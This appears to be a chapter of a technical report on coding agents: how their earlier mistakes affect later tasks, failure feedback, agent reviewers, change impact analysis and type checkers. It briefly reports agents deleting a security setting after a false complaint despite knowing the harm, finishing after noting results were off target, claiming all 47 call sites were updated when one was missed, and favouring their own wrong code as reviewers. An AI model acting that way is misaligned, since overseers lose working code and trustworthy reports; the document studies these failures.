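Some of that difference arises because hard requests tend to follow other hard requests. The researchers therefore had three of the models attempt the same requests starting from the developers' code. Kimi K3 failed 25.0% of the requests when it continued from its own code after a miss, and 5.6% when it started from the developers' code. The rates were 28.5% and 13.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and 21.8% and 13.1% for Claude Fable 5. For Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, the broken code itself clearly made the next request harder. The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, since its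 95% confidence interval includes zero.

Agents can copy their own mistakes into later work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, describes an agent working on unidiff, a Python library that reads patches. Its first task was to add a function that reads a patch from text. The agent's code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let the library's main class accept text directly. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it reused its earlier line-splitting code and failed for the same reason.

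Agents also rarely go back and repair such mistakes. In BOBA-Bench, only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain passed again, depending on the model, and most of those repairs came within one or two requests. Failure rates rose as unrepaired mistakes accumulated, from 8–12% of requests with none to 67–93% of requests with five or more. However, the requests with many unrepaired mistakes came late in chains that were already going badly, so these figures don't measure how much each extra mistake contributes.

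### Telling the agent that something is wrong

A person who uses the program may notice that something is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether that much information is enough for an agent to repair its work. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one round to fix the work. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points across models and was statistically clear for seven of the ten.

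The message made the difference, because starting a new conversation on the same broken code without the message didn't help. After a successful repair, agents failed 3% to 12% of the next requests, compared with 23% to 31% after a failed repair. Some of that gap may exist because the mistakes that agents repaired were milder.

The repairs also broke working tests, raising the share of chains in which this happened at some point by 3 to 9 percentage points. The agent had to guess what was wrong, so it sometimes changed code that had been right. Each chain also took 47 to 294 more calls to the model.

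Naming the failing tests once worked about as well as rejecting the work three times without details. When the researchers rejected the work of GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3 for up to eight rounds, the share of misses repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59%, with little improvement after the fourth round.

In these experiments the message came from hidden tests, which real users don't have, and users sometimes complain about correct work. To simulate this, the researchers rejected some correct submissions at random. Rejecting one in ten lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, while rejecting half removed most of the benefit.

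### Agents as reviewers

A second agent could easily supply such messages if it could recognise faulty work. To test this, each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half correct and half wrong. The models wrote and ran their own tests in at least 94% of reviews, but their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The Claude and GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The GPT models each accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong implementations, but only between 37% and 52% of other models' wrong implementations.

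A strict reviewer is even less useful in ordinary use, where most submissions are correct. About 9% of the requests in BOBA-Bench introduced a new failure. If 9 of 100 submissions were wrong, GPT-6 Astra would reject about 58 of the 100 at its measured rates, and only 5 of those rejections would be justified. Claude Opus 5.5 would reject about 9 and be right about 2 of them. False alarms as frequent as GPT-6 Astra's would remove most of the benefit of telling agents that their work has failed.

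These cases were difficult because another agent had already judged every wrong implementation complete, usually after running its own tests. The reviewers might do better on more obvious faults.

### Looking again without a failing test

A user with no evidence of a fault can still ask the agent to check its work again. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens when a model gets this request repeatedly. They took 20 programming-contest problems and 40 submitted C++ programs for each, some correct and some not. In each round, the model looked for bugs and made changes, given only the current code, with no failing test and no record of its earlier edits.

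The researchers measured two rates per round:

repair rate = probability that an incorrect program becomes correct

damage rate = probability that a correct program becomes incorrect

The table shows results from models set to always give the same answer to the same prompt. The damage rates come from runs that began with correct programs, and the repair rates from runs that began with incorrect ones.

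| Model | How it edited | Damage rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One replacement per round | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Rewriting the whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | One replacement per round | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rewriting the whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |

Damage was more likely than repair in every row. Some runs never settled and kept adding and removing the same changes. A few of these alternated between a correct and an incorrect version, so whether the final program worked depended on when the run stopped.

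Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen associated with the model classifying code as buggy. When they suppressed it, the model stopped editing, so it left every correct program intact but repaired none of the incorrect ones.

Both models are small and old, and the programs were single files with a median length of about 40 lines. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6 Astra, did much better in BOBA-Bench's false-alarm experiment, where about 98% of their unnecessary repair rounds left the work passing its tests. Unlike the models in the contest experiment, they could run code and tests before changing anything.

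Stronger models can still damage correct work when they have no way to check a complaint. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) falsely blamed agents for a problem after the agents' work had been verified as correct. The facts that would have settled the matter were on systems the agents couldn't reach. In one task, a manager blamed an error on a website's security certificate setting. An agent found that there was no replacement certificate and recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway. Of 14 recent models tested in Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60% of runs.

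*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites studies in which models broke code that already passed its tests, either when they refined it without running it or when a reviewing agent edited it. Asking an agent to recheck its work is therefore safer when the request includes something it can run, such as a failing test or an input that gives the wrong output.

### Successive maintenance tasks

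The study by Pan, Zhang and colleagues, which contains the unidiff case, also compares agents' code with developers' code. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

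Agents' success rate on the new task was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. When success also required all tests from earlier tasks to pass, the rate was 14.0 points lower, falling from 33.6% to 19.6%.

In 68% of the pairs, the agent's code was already failing an earlier test when the new task began. Agents ended only 1.9% of these tasks with every test passing. Much of the 14-point gap therefore comes from the scoring, which counts an old failure against the agent until someone repairs it. But in the same pairs, agents that started from their own code also did worse on the new task alone, solving it 7.6 points less often.

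When the agent's code passed all earlier tests, the difference on the new task was 1.4 points, and the confidence interval included zero. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents do worse when building on their own code mainly because of failures left in it, not because it is harder to maintain. They also measured properties of the agents' earlier changes, such as their size, their complexity and the number of places that depended on them. None predicted when an agent would fail starting from its own code but succeed starting from the developers' code.

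Their CronTab case shows the risk of relying on earlier tests alone. CronTab, part of a Python library that reads schedules, is the project from the previous section that relied on Python 2 names such as `xrange`. The agent fixed the symptom in one function, whereas the developer's definitions covered the whole file. The agent's fix still passed the tests for that task and the next one.

Later changes from the project's history added code that used the shared definitions. The third task was to accept "-sun" as the end of a range of weekdays. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, 8 of the 10 tests failed with a NameError, which Python raises when code uses an undefined name. The errors were in code unrelated to weekdays.

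The case is slightly artificial, because the later code was written for a codebase that already had the definitions. A programmer adding that code to the agent's version would probably have seen the error immediately. The case still shows that a fix can pass every test available at the time and leave a fault that appears later. On average, such cases didn't put agents at a disadvantage. Among tasks where the agent's code passed all earlier tests and hadn't already solved the new task, 36 succeeded only when built on the developers' code and 53 only when built on the agent's.

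### Broken behaviour or untidy code?

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reach a less favourable result for agents in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* Their method, CodeThread, turns an existing benchmark task into two steps. First, they delete the bodies of the functions the task concerns and ask an agent to restore them. They keep only restorations that pass the project's existing tests and leave the benchmark's original problem unsolved. An agent then tries to solve that problem, once on the restored code and once on the developers' code.

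In tests of four models on four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, and the unweighted average drop over all 16 was 3.8 points.

All the agents' code had passed its tests, but changes in how the restored code validated input or handled errors predicted which follow-up tasks would fail. For example, an agent might add a check that rejects input the developers' version accepted, or return an empty value where their version raised an error. Among tasks where only one version of the code led to success, the odds that it was the developers' version were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. Standard measures of the restored code's complexity and length didn't predict failure, which suggests that untidy code wasn't the problem.

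The existing tests had missed this difference in behaviour, much like the CronTab fault. A language model traced the failing test to one of these changes in about a fifth of the cases it examined, but most of the failures behind the drop remain unexplained.

The table compares success on the next task with success on the same task from the developers' code.

| Study | State of the agent's earlier code | Success on the next task |
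|---|---|---|
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | Passed its hidden tests | 1 point lower on average (11 models) |
| *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* | Contained an unnoticed miss | 8.7 to 19.4 points lower (3 models) |
| Pan and colleagues | Passed all earlier tests | 1.4 points lower, possibly by chance |
| Pan and colleagues | Failed at least one earlier test | 7.6 points lower |
| Patel and colleagues | Passed the existing tests | From 13.1 points lower to 6.2 higher (16 combinations) |

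The first two studies agree closely that broken behaviour accounts for most of the later harm. CodeThread's results are consistent with this if "broken" includes behaviour that no test had checked. CodeThread used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each task only once per condition, so chance affected its individual results more.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest case for blaming the structure of the code, but its design can't confirm that explanation. In each of 100 tasks, two agents move a project towards a later version over up to 20 rounds. One agent studies the failing tests and writes requirements, and the other edits the code. Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than 25% of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, exceeded 50%.

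Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to poor maintainability. They note that, on problems the models solved, developers' code scored better on a standard maintainability index than code from any of the 20 models. However, no agent in the study worked from the developers' code at the same stage, so the results can't separate the effects of poor structure from those of earlier mistakes. The agent that edits the code is also forbidden to run tests, which probably makes regressions more common than in normal use.

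These studies provide little evidence about large, old systems. The typical project in SWE-Maintain has under 2,000 lines of Python, and each sequence is only three tasks long. An agent can read much of such a project before each change, so confusing structure may not hinder it much. It could hinder the agent more in a program of a million lines.

The difference between agents' and developers' code may also matter less than the differences among agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 real pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from five commercial agents and from human developers, and follows the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans.

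In all four benchmark studies, agents also did the later work. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on the agents' code, but would have needed to recruit too many developers. Code that doesn't hinder the next agent could still be slow and confusing for a person to read.

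## Listing what a change may affect before editing

*Change impact analysis* means listing the places a change may affect. An agent can use the list to decide when to stop editing, and a reviewer can check the finished change against it.

An agent should start the list before making the first edit. If it renames a function and then searches for callers of the new name, a tool that reads only the current files will find none, because the callers still use the old name.

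### Four ways to find dependent places

The table applies four methods to the shop example, supposing that the price function has the name `get_price`.

| Method | What it returns | A place it misses | Something it reports needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Every line that contains `get_price` | The configuration value of 500 | A comment about a supplier's function with the same name |
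| A language server's find-references | Every place that the server links to this definition | The plugin, which holds the name in a string | The line that imports the function into the tax code |
| Call or dependency graph | Code connected to the function, directly or through other code | The browser code, which receives the price as JSON | A confirmation email that is right again once the cart total is |
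| Change history | Files that often changed in the same commits as the function's file | A plugin that someone added last week | A version file that changes with every release |

Text search works on any kind of file, including documents and configuration, but the amount of irrelevant material it returns depends on the name being searched for. In *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, Xu (2026) had agents list the call sites of functions in Hono, a web framework. When the agents used text search, all the call sites they listed for `decodeBase64` were real, but only 7% of those they listed for `parseAccept` were.

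A *language server* is a program that analyses a project's code and reports information about it, such as where a function is defined. Microsoft introduced the Language Server Protocol, a standard for communicating with these servers. *SWE-Master* (2026) explains that the protocol lets one server per language work with many code editors. Agents can query the same servers. The find-references request lists the places where a function is used, leaving out uses of other functions with the same name.

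Xu compared the two methods on five functions in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The language server was Pyright, a type checker that can also answer such requests. Of the call sites Claude Opus 4.8 listed, 76% were correct when it used text search and 100% when it used Pyright. The perfect score is partly due to Pyright also supplying the answer key. With either method, the agent found about two-thirds of the call sites, and Xu attributes the misses to its lack of thoroughness. When the agent had both tools, it did no better than with text search alone.

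### What graphs and change history add

A *call graph* links each function to the functions it calls. A *dependency graph* can also record imports, inheritance and other relations. Both let an agent trace a change's effects through several steps. One tool in *How Should Agents See Code?* uses the term "blast radius" for everything that depends on a change directly or indirectly, and estimates it. But *EA-Graph* (2026) notes that these graphs typically include a lookup table without its individual entries. If the shop kept its tax rates in one table, such a graph couldn't show which code relies on the rate for books.

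Whether code depends on changed code is also a poor predictor of whether it needs an edit. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) examined 263 bug-fixing commits from Java projects and labelled each changed piece of code as part of the fix, a consequence of it, or unrelated. There were about five consequences per commit. A list of everything directly connected to the fix contained only 23.5% of the consequences, and 15.8% of the list's entries were consequences.

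These figures are low because the list followed connections for only one step, included the functions that the changed code calls as well as its callers, and missed consequences that were new methods, which no search of the old code could find. When language models refined the list using the bug report, recall rose to 33.8% and precision to 32.9%. In a preliminary study by the same researchers (2025), GPT-5 worked without a dependency list and had a median score of zero on a measure that combines precision and recall.

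The labels are also uncertain. Three of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 commits, and the consequences listed by any two of them overlapped by only about half. They often disagreed about whether an edit was part of the fix or a result of it.

Change history can reveal connections that aren't visible in the code. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) cites a study of Apache projects in which 91% of the pairs that tended to change together had no static dependency. The usual method looks for past commits that contain the files a developer is now editing and suggests the other files in those commits. GitCF also compares the wording of commit messages, code changes and linked bug reports.

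Kitabayashi and Kobayashi tested GitCF on 543 real incomplete changes, which developers had completed in a later commit. In 40.3% of cases, it put a forgotten place among its first ten suggestions, compared with 32.2% for the best earlier method. In one case, a developer of the HBase database raised the version of the Thrift library in the project's main `pom.xml` file but forgot a version rule in `hbase-thrift/pom.xml`. The main file changes alongside many unrelated files, so an earlier method ranked the forgotten file seventh. GitCF ranked it second, apparently because the word "thrift" matched earlier commits. Methods that rely only on which files changed together also can suggest little for a new project or a rarely edited file.

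*Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (Fattha, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared many search methods on 105 bug reports and feature requests whose solutions changed several files. All the methods largely missed new files and documentation. The study also somewhat weakens the case for graph-based search. Claude Haiku 4.5, exploring the repository freely over many turns, identified the files to change better than four published search systems running on the same model, including CoSIL, the graph-based system that did well at finding relevant lines in *SWE-Explore*.

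### Renaming with text search or a language server

Xu also tested whether these methods help agents complete an edit. The task was to rename six functions in Requests, each used in two to six files. A run failed if the library no longer loaded or if a text search still found the old name.

| How the agent found the uses | Runs that passed | Files fully updated | Runs that missed a place |
|---|---|---|---|
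| Text search | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Language server, locations only | 67% | 93.0% | 33% |
| Language server, locations with nearby lines | 83% | 95.8% | 17% |

Showing the nearby lines helped because the agent no longer had to open each file to see how that file used the function. File reads fell from about 15 per run to about 3.

Even so, both language-server set-ups failed to rename `default_hooks` completely, because they missed a comment that mentioned it. Find-references omits names in comments and ordinary strings by design, because the language doesn't treat them as references to the function. A test that counts a leftover comment as a failure therefore favours text search, even though the comment can't break the program. An outdated name in a string can break it, as the shop's plugin shows.

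Xu obtained these results only after preparing the language server's index, which is its stored record of where the project uses each name. Without preparation, Pyright returned one reference, the definition itself, instead of 14. Waiting 40 seconds didn't fix this, but opening every source file did, which took about 15 seconds for a library of only 19 files. An incomplete answer looks like a complete one, so an agent may conclude that nothing else uses the function. Results also depend on the choice of server. Another Python server found only 5 references to a function for which Pyright found 14.

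The study is preliminary, with six functions and two or three runs of each. A rename is also the easiest case for text search, because every place that needs changing contains the old name, which isn't true of the shop's switch to cents.

### How CodePlan works

CodePlan, the 2023 system by Bairi and colleagues, uses a dependency graph to decide where to edit next. It works as follows:

1. It builds a graph of the repository's classes, methods, fields and imports. The links record relations such as "calls", "inherits from" and "uses".
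2. A language model makes the seed edit.
3. CodePlan compares the code before and after the edit and classifies the change, for example as a change to a method's body or to its signature (its name, inputs and return type).
4. It runs a *may-impact analysis*, which uses the type of change to choose which links to follow. The result is a set of places that may need an edit.
5. It gives the model each of those places in turn, along with the earlier edits and an explanation of how the place is connected to them. The model either makes a *derived edit* or answers that no change is needed.
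6. It classifies each derived edit in the same way, which can add more places. When none remain, it runs a build or type checker, and any errors start a new round.

These are some of the rules for step 4:

| What the edit changed | Places that may need an edit |
|---|---|
| A method's signature | Its callers, and related methods that override it or that it overrides |
| Only a method's body | Its callers if the edit affects an object they can access, otherwise none |
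| A class, by adding a field | The constructors, which set up new objects of the class, and its parent and child classes |
| An import | The statements that use the imported module |

CodePlan keeps the old links until it has dealt with the code they lead to, so after a rename it can still find the callers that use the old name.

CodePlan also missed fewer changes when it told the model about earlier edits and related code. In one C# project, it edited all 151 blocks of code that the developers had changed. When the model didn't have this information, CodePlan missed 39 blocks in the first round and still missed 30 after two more rounds.

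### Following dependencies compared with following errors

A simpler approach is to make the seed edit, run a build or type checker, and have the model fix whatever errors appear. Bairi and colleagues compared the two approaches, using GPT-4 and the same kind of background information for both. The error-driven method used the build for the first three projects below, which are in C#, and Pyright for the others, which are in Python. Block counts include the seed edits.

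| Project | Blocks the developers changed | Missed by CodePlan | Missed by error-driven repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal project, new logging system | 151 | 0 | 69 |
| Second internal project, new logging system | 438 | 0 | 101 |
| Reactive Streams, new test framework | 58 | 0 | 6 |
| Whisper | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Audiocraft | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| JARVIS | 11 | 0 | 10 |

In Audiocraft and JARVIS, Pyright reported no errors after the seed edit, so error-driven repair stopped without making any derived edits. Stricter settings reduced the misses in Whisper from five to two but made no difference in Audiocraft or JARVIS.

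In Audiocraft, a function that loads a model had used the fixed file name `all_in_one.pt`. The seed edit let callers supply the name, with an empty value as the default. Existing calls could omit the new input and remain valid, but they no longer used the old file name. The developers had updated three more blocks of code, and CodePlan found all three by following the links from the function to its callers.

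In JARVIS, the seed edit made a function read an extra entry, `api_endpoint`, from a dictionary (a collection of named values). A caller that didn't supply the entry would cause an error when the program ran. Pyright reported nothing, because callers were still passing a dictionary to a function that expected one, but CodePlan found all ten derived edits.

The comparison shows that an absence of errors is weak evidence that a change is complete, but it covers only six projects. CodePlan ignored configuration files and connections that exist only while a program runs, so in the shop it would miss the limit of 500 and probably the plugin. The comparison also didn't include an agent that searches the repository on its own, as today's agents do.

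More recent tools mostly let the agent query a graph and decide for itself what to edit. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents using CodeGraph, which can list everything that depends on a given function and updates itself as the agent edits. The agents could still use text search for configuration files, documents and error messages. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) warns that a tool's answer can mix facts from before and after an edit if the tool combines the live files with separately updated indexes.

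The benefit of listing affected files before editing may depend on project size. In one refactoring described in Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases*, an agent with only local search tools changed 2 of 7 affected files, while an agent with indexed search found all 7. In Sourcegraph's benchmark, indexed search raised scores in projects of 400,000 to 2 million lines but slightly lowered them in smaller ones. Sourcegraph sells code search, so its figures need independent confirmation.

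### Groups of related names

Sometimes the places that need changing are related in meaning but have no direct connection in the code. When the Flink developers renamed JoinHint to QueryHint, they also renamed the method `capitalizeJoinHints`. Asking a language server for references to the class `JoinHintsResolver` wouldn't return that method, because the method has its own definition.

Bellur and colleagues built CoRenameAgent for such cases. The developer makes one rename, and an agent infers a rule from it. The rule has a pattern, such as "change Join to Query", and can include exceptions. A second agent proposes other renames in the same file, and the developer accepts or rejects each one. For example, if the developer rejects a change to a public method, the system can add the condition that public methods keep their names.

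CoRenameAgent makes the accepted changes with the code editor's own rename command, which updates references and rejects invalid renames. A separate find-and-replace tool updates comments. A third agent then looks for more files by tracing how data flows to and from the renamed code and by searching for the old names in nearby folders. The process repeats until the agent finds no new files, for at most three rounds. CoRenameAgent correctly renamed 19 of the 24 Flink elements, compared with 6 for Claude Code.

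On a benchmark of 157 groups of renames, CoRenameAgent had 53% recall and 45% precision, while Codex had 73% recall and 28% precision. Codex's higher recall could be worth the extra wrong names in a list that someone will check, but not in changes that an agent applies unsupervised. CoRenameAgent's precision also benefited from a simulated developer who knew the right answers and reviewed its proposals but not Codex's. On 79 of the groups, removing this feedback and the refined rules raised CoRenameAgent's recall from 56% to 64% but cut its precision from 47% to 11%.

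### Keeping a written list

Since each method misses different things, a practical procedure combines them:

1. Before editing, write down what will change for other code. In the shop, the function will keep its name but return cents instead of dollars.
2. Get all references from a fully indexed language server. Search the whole repository for the function's name as well, including documents and configuration. Keep everything that either method finds.
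3. Search for the other names under which the value travels, such as the JSON field and the database column. Use a dependency graph and the change history for further suggestions.
4. Mark each entry "change" or "leave", and give a reason.
5. After any edit that alters an interface, meaning what other code can rely on, repeat the search for the code just edited.
6. Stop when every entry has a decision and the agent has made every edit marked "change".

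Part of the shop's list might look like this:

| Entry | Found by | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax code | References and text | Change | It treats the price as dollars |
| Import line in the tax code | References and text | Leave | The function keeps its name |
| Loyalty plugin | Text | Change | It awards points per dollar |
| Comment about the supplier's `get_price` | Text | Leave | It concerns a different function |
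| Browser code | Text search for the JSON field | Change | It displays the number as dollars |
| Limit of 500 for manual checks | Change history | Change | The limit is in dollars |

The reasons let a reviewer disagree with a particular decision, including a decision to leave a place alone.

Step 5 depends on how the agent makes each edit. If the agent changes the cart total to return cents, it adds every place that uses the total to the list. If the cart code converts its result back to dollars before returning it, those places can stay as they are.

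In *StateHarness*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure. Before an agent changes an interface or deletes a file, their system searches for callers, tests and documents that the change may affect. The agent inspects the results and records what it decides. Before finishing, the agent is supposed to make each necessary follow-up edit or record why none is needed.

The system raised Claude Code's pass rate on checks of related code and documents from 87.0% to 95.4% in a set of refactoring tasks using Claude Sonnet 5. The rate rose from 82.7% to 94.4% for imports and from 90.9% to 100% for documents, but stayed at 93.3% for call sites. Runs with the system took 38% longer. In a separate test on sequences of related bugs, agents using the system fixed more bugs but broke 23 tests that had passed before, compared with 16 for Claude Code alone.

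StateHarness also gives the agent reminders and occasionally has a separate session review its notes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the list. Recording a problem also doesn't ensure that the agent fixes it. In one task, the agent wrote down that its results were off target and might need more work, then finished without trying again.

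## What type checkers catch, what they miss, and whether agents benefit

A type checker can automatically list some of the places that a change affects. After the seed edit, it checks uses of the changed code against the new definition, including uses in files the agent never opened, and reports those that no longer fit. Because the check is static, it needs no test data.

The examples below use mypy, a type checker for Python. Pyright, Pyre and Pyrefly do the same job with different defaults.

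### From a changed interface to a list of errors

The shop's price function and tax code might look like this:

```python
# prices.py
def get_price(item: Item) -> float:
    ...

# tax.py
from prices import Item, get_price

def tax(item: Item, rate: float) -> float:
    return get_price(item) * rate
```

According to the annotations, `get_price` takes an `Item` and returns a `float`, Python's usual type for decimal numbers. To check the last line, mypy looks up that definition and confirms that the call supplies one `Item`. It then infers that a `float` times a `float` is a `float`, which matches the declared return type of `tax`.

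Suppose the shop starts selling abroad and the agent adds a required input, `currency`, to `get_price`. Each old call is now one input short, and mypy lists them:

```
tax.py:5: error: Missing positional argument "currency" in call to "get_price"  [call-arg]
discount.py:11: error: Missing positional argument "currency" in call to "get_price"  [call-arg]
shipping.py:8: error: Missing positional argument "currency" in call to "get_price"  [call-arg]
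```

*Type Errors for Better Agent-Assisted Development*, a PyCon DE talk by an engineer who works on Pyrefly at Meta, gives an example in which a developer asks Claude to add an argument to a function. Claude reports that it has updated all 47 call sites, but it missed one. A person is unlikely to check 47 places by hand, whereas a type checker compares every call it can analyze with the function's signature.

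mypy's *Error codes enabled by default* covers two other common changes. If the agent renames the function, mypy reports that the module `prices` has no attribute `get_price`. If the function can now return `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because some items have no price, mypy reports that the tax code can't multiply `None` by a number.

After a rename, a type checker can report fewer errors than there are places to fix. When a file imports a name that no longer exists, mypy reports the import line and gives the name the type `Any`, which permits every operation, so it accepts the calls further down the file. It reports those calls as undefined names only after someone corrects the import, so the agent has to run the checker again after each round of repairs.

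An optional new input produces no errors at all, as CodePlan's Audiocraft case showed.

### Exhaustiveness checking

An *enumeration* is a type with a fixed set of named values. Adding a value is a change that ordinary checking often misses, since every existing use of the type is still valid. Programmers can make the checker report the places that don't handle the new value:

```python
class Unit(Enum):
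    PIECE = 1
    KILOGRAM = 2

def price_label(unit: Unit) -> str:
    match unit:
        case Unit.PIECE:
            return "each"
        case Unit.KILOGRAM:
            return "per kg"
        case _:
            assert_never(unit)
```

The checker starts with both possible values and removes one at each case, so none are left at the last line. The function `assert_never` accepts only the type `Never`, which has no values, so the checker allows the call only if it can prove that the program never reaches it. If the shop adds `LITRE` and a programmer forgets to update the `match` statement, that value is still left at the last line, and the checker reports an error. Python's *Unreachable Code and Exhaustiveness Checking* describes how checkers catch this kind of omission. adamj.eu's *Python type hints* (2022) shows the error message for a similar one, which names the unhandled value.

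The technique works only where someone set it up beforehand. If the last case had returned an empty label, litres would have matched it without a type error. Pyright and mypy also have settings that require every `match` statement to cover all values, but a catch-all case satisfies mypy's version, according to its *Error codes for optional checks*.

### Why dollars to cents raises no error

When the agent switches `get_price` to cents, it also changes the declared return type from `float` to `int`, the type for whole numbers. The code that calculates tax still multiplies the result by the rate. mypy reports nothing there or anywhere else that depends on `get_price`.

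The cause is a deliberate exception in Python's typing rules. According to Python's *Special types in annotations*, an `int` is acceptable where the annotation is `float`, even though `int` is not a subtype of `float`. mypy's *Duck type compatibility* illustrates why with a function that converts degrees to radians. The function's input is annotated as `float`, and a programmer can pass it 90 without having to write 90.0.

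The exception works in only one direction. If the shop had started with cents and switched to dollars, mypy would have reported every place that put the price into something declared as `int`, but only because the two units happened to have different types. A switch from dollars to euros, or from kilograms to pounds, can leave the type as `float` throughout, and then no type checker can detect code that still uses the old unit.

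Missed updates of this kind occur in real projects. *PAGENT* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) studied failed patches by agents running on 2024 models. In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, two functions assumed that a matrix had enough columns and crashed on tall ones. Two of the agents corrected `is_upper` but left the same fault in `_eval_is_upper_hessenberg`. SymPy gives tall and square matrices the same type, so a type checker would not catch the second fault.

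The checker also depends on annotations that may be out of date. *Automating Just-In-Time Python Type Annotation Updating* (2026) tested a system that proposes new annotations after code changes. When the system used Pyre to validate its proposals, Pyre rejected some correct annotations and accepted some incorrect ones.

### Code and data outside the checker's reach

Several of the shop's dependent places would escape mypy even if the agent had changed the function's inputs:

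| Dependent place | Why mypy reports nothing |
|---|---|
| Monthly report script | By default, mypy skips the body of any function that has no annotations |
| Loyalty plugin | It finds the function by a name in a string while the program runs |
| Browser code | It is in JavaScript, which mypy doesn't read |
| Configuration value | The number is in a data file, with no unit |
| Database column | The old rows are data, not code |

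The monthly report script is the easiest of these to type-check. mypy's *Common issues and solutions* recommends adding annotations, or using `--check-untyped-defs` where that isn't possible. The option is limited because an input without an annotation still has the type `Any`, and so does almost anything the code calculates from it.

`Any` also enters well-annotated programs through data. Python's standard function for reading JSON, `json.loads`, returns `Any`. adamj.eu's *Python type hints* (2021) explains that it has to, because callers can customize the decoding to produce any Python type. PyYAML, which reads YAML, also returns `Any`. A program can convert the incoming data into a declared type and reject anything that doesn't fit. This catches a missing field or text in place of a number, but it doesn't catch 334 cents being read as 334 dollars, because 334 is a valid number either way.

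Other gaps come from the checker's settings. With one option set, mypy silently replaces every module it can't find with `Any`. A `# type: ignore` comment suppresses errors on its line. mypy also skips code it considers unreachable, sometimes wrongly from the programmer's point of view. Its final count of checked files includes files in which it skipped every function.

### Renaming the function or returning a money class

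A developer can design the switch to cents so that the checker does notice it. One way is to rename the function to `get_price_cents` and delete the old name. Another is to keep the name and return a dedicated class in place of a number:

```python
class Money:
    def __init__(self, cents: int) -> None:
        self.cents = cents

def get_price(item: Item) -> Money:
    ...
```

`Money` is neither an `int` nor a `float`, and it defines no arithmetic, so the tax code's multiplication is now an error, as is passing a price to a function that expects a `float`. The table compares the two repairs, assuming that each piece of Python code imports `get_price` by name and calls it directly.

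| Dependent place | Renamed function | Money class |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt page, cart total, tax, discount, shipping | Error at the import | Error at the calculation or comparison |
| Monthly report script | Error at the import, if that line is outside any function | No error by default, but the script crashes at its first calculation |
| Loyalty plugin | No error, but the plugin crashes when it looks up the old name | No error, but the plugin crashes when it calculates the points |
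| Python code that writes the JSON field or database column | Error at the import | Usually no error, but Python crashes when it tries to convert or store the object |
| Browser code, existing database rows, API document | No error | No error |

Renaming the function reveals more places that may need changes before the code runs. But an agent can clear those errors with a single find-and-replace. The tax code then calls `get_price_cents` and still treats the result as dollars. With the money class, the error appears at the calculation, where someone has to decide what the number means. An agent can still avoid that decision by writing `get_price(item).cents * rate`, but the unit is then visible on that line.

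The money class also leaves some errors undetected. Python can insert any object into text, so a line that only prints the price produces no error and shows the customer a meaningless description of the object. A comparison such as `get_price(item) == 3.34` is never true, but mypy reports it only with the option `--strict-equality`.

A lighter alternative, `NewType`, doesn't help with this problem. Python's *Type aliases* explains that if `Cents` is defined as a `NewType` of `int`, a checker treats it roughly as a subclass of `int`. The checker therefore still accepts a `Cents` value wherever the old code takes an `int` or a `float`. `NewType` catches the opposite mistake, passing a plain number to a function that takes `Cents`.

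Both repairs break code that uses `get_price` from outside the repository. If that matters, the developer can leave `get_price` returning dollars, mark it as deprecated and add `get_price_cents` beside it. The shop then keeps working, and an optional mypy check lists the remaining uses of `get_price` it can detect.

### The Pyrefly experiment

A checker that can reveal missed updates is useful to an agent only if the agent acts on the errors. The Pyrefly team tested whether access to a type checker helps agents finish their tasks. Pyrefly's *Talk*, a transcript from the PyCon US 2026 Typing Conference, reports two experiments:

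| | Public benchmark | Internal benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | MetaSWEBench, from Meta's own code |
| Annotations in the code | Generally sparse | Generally thorough |
| Type checker | Pyrefly | Pyre |
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus |
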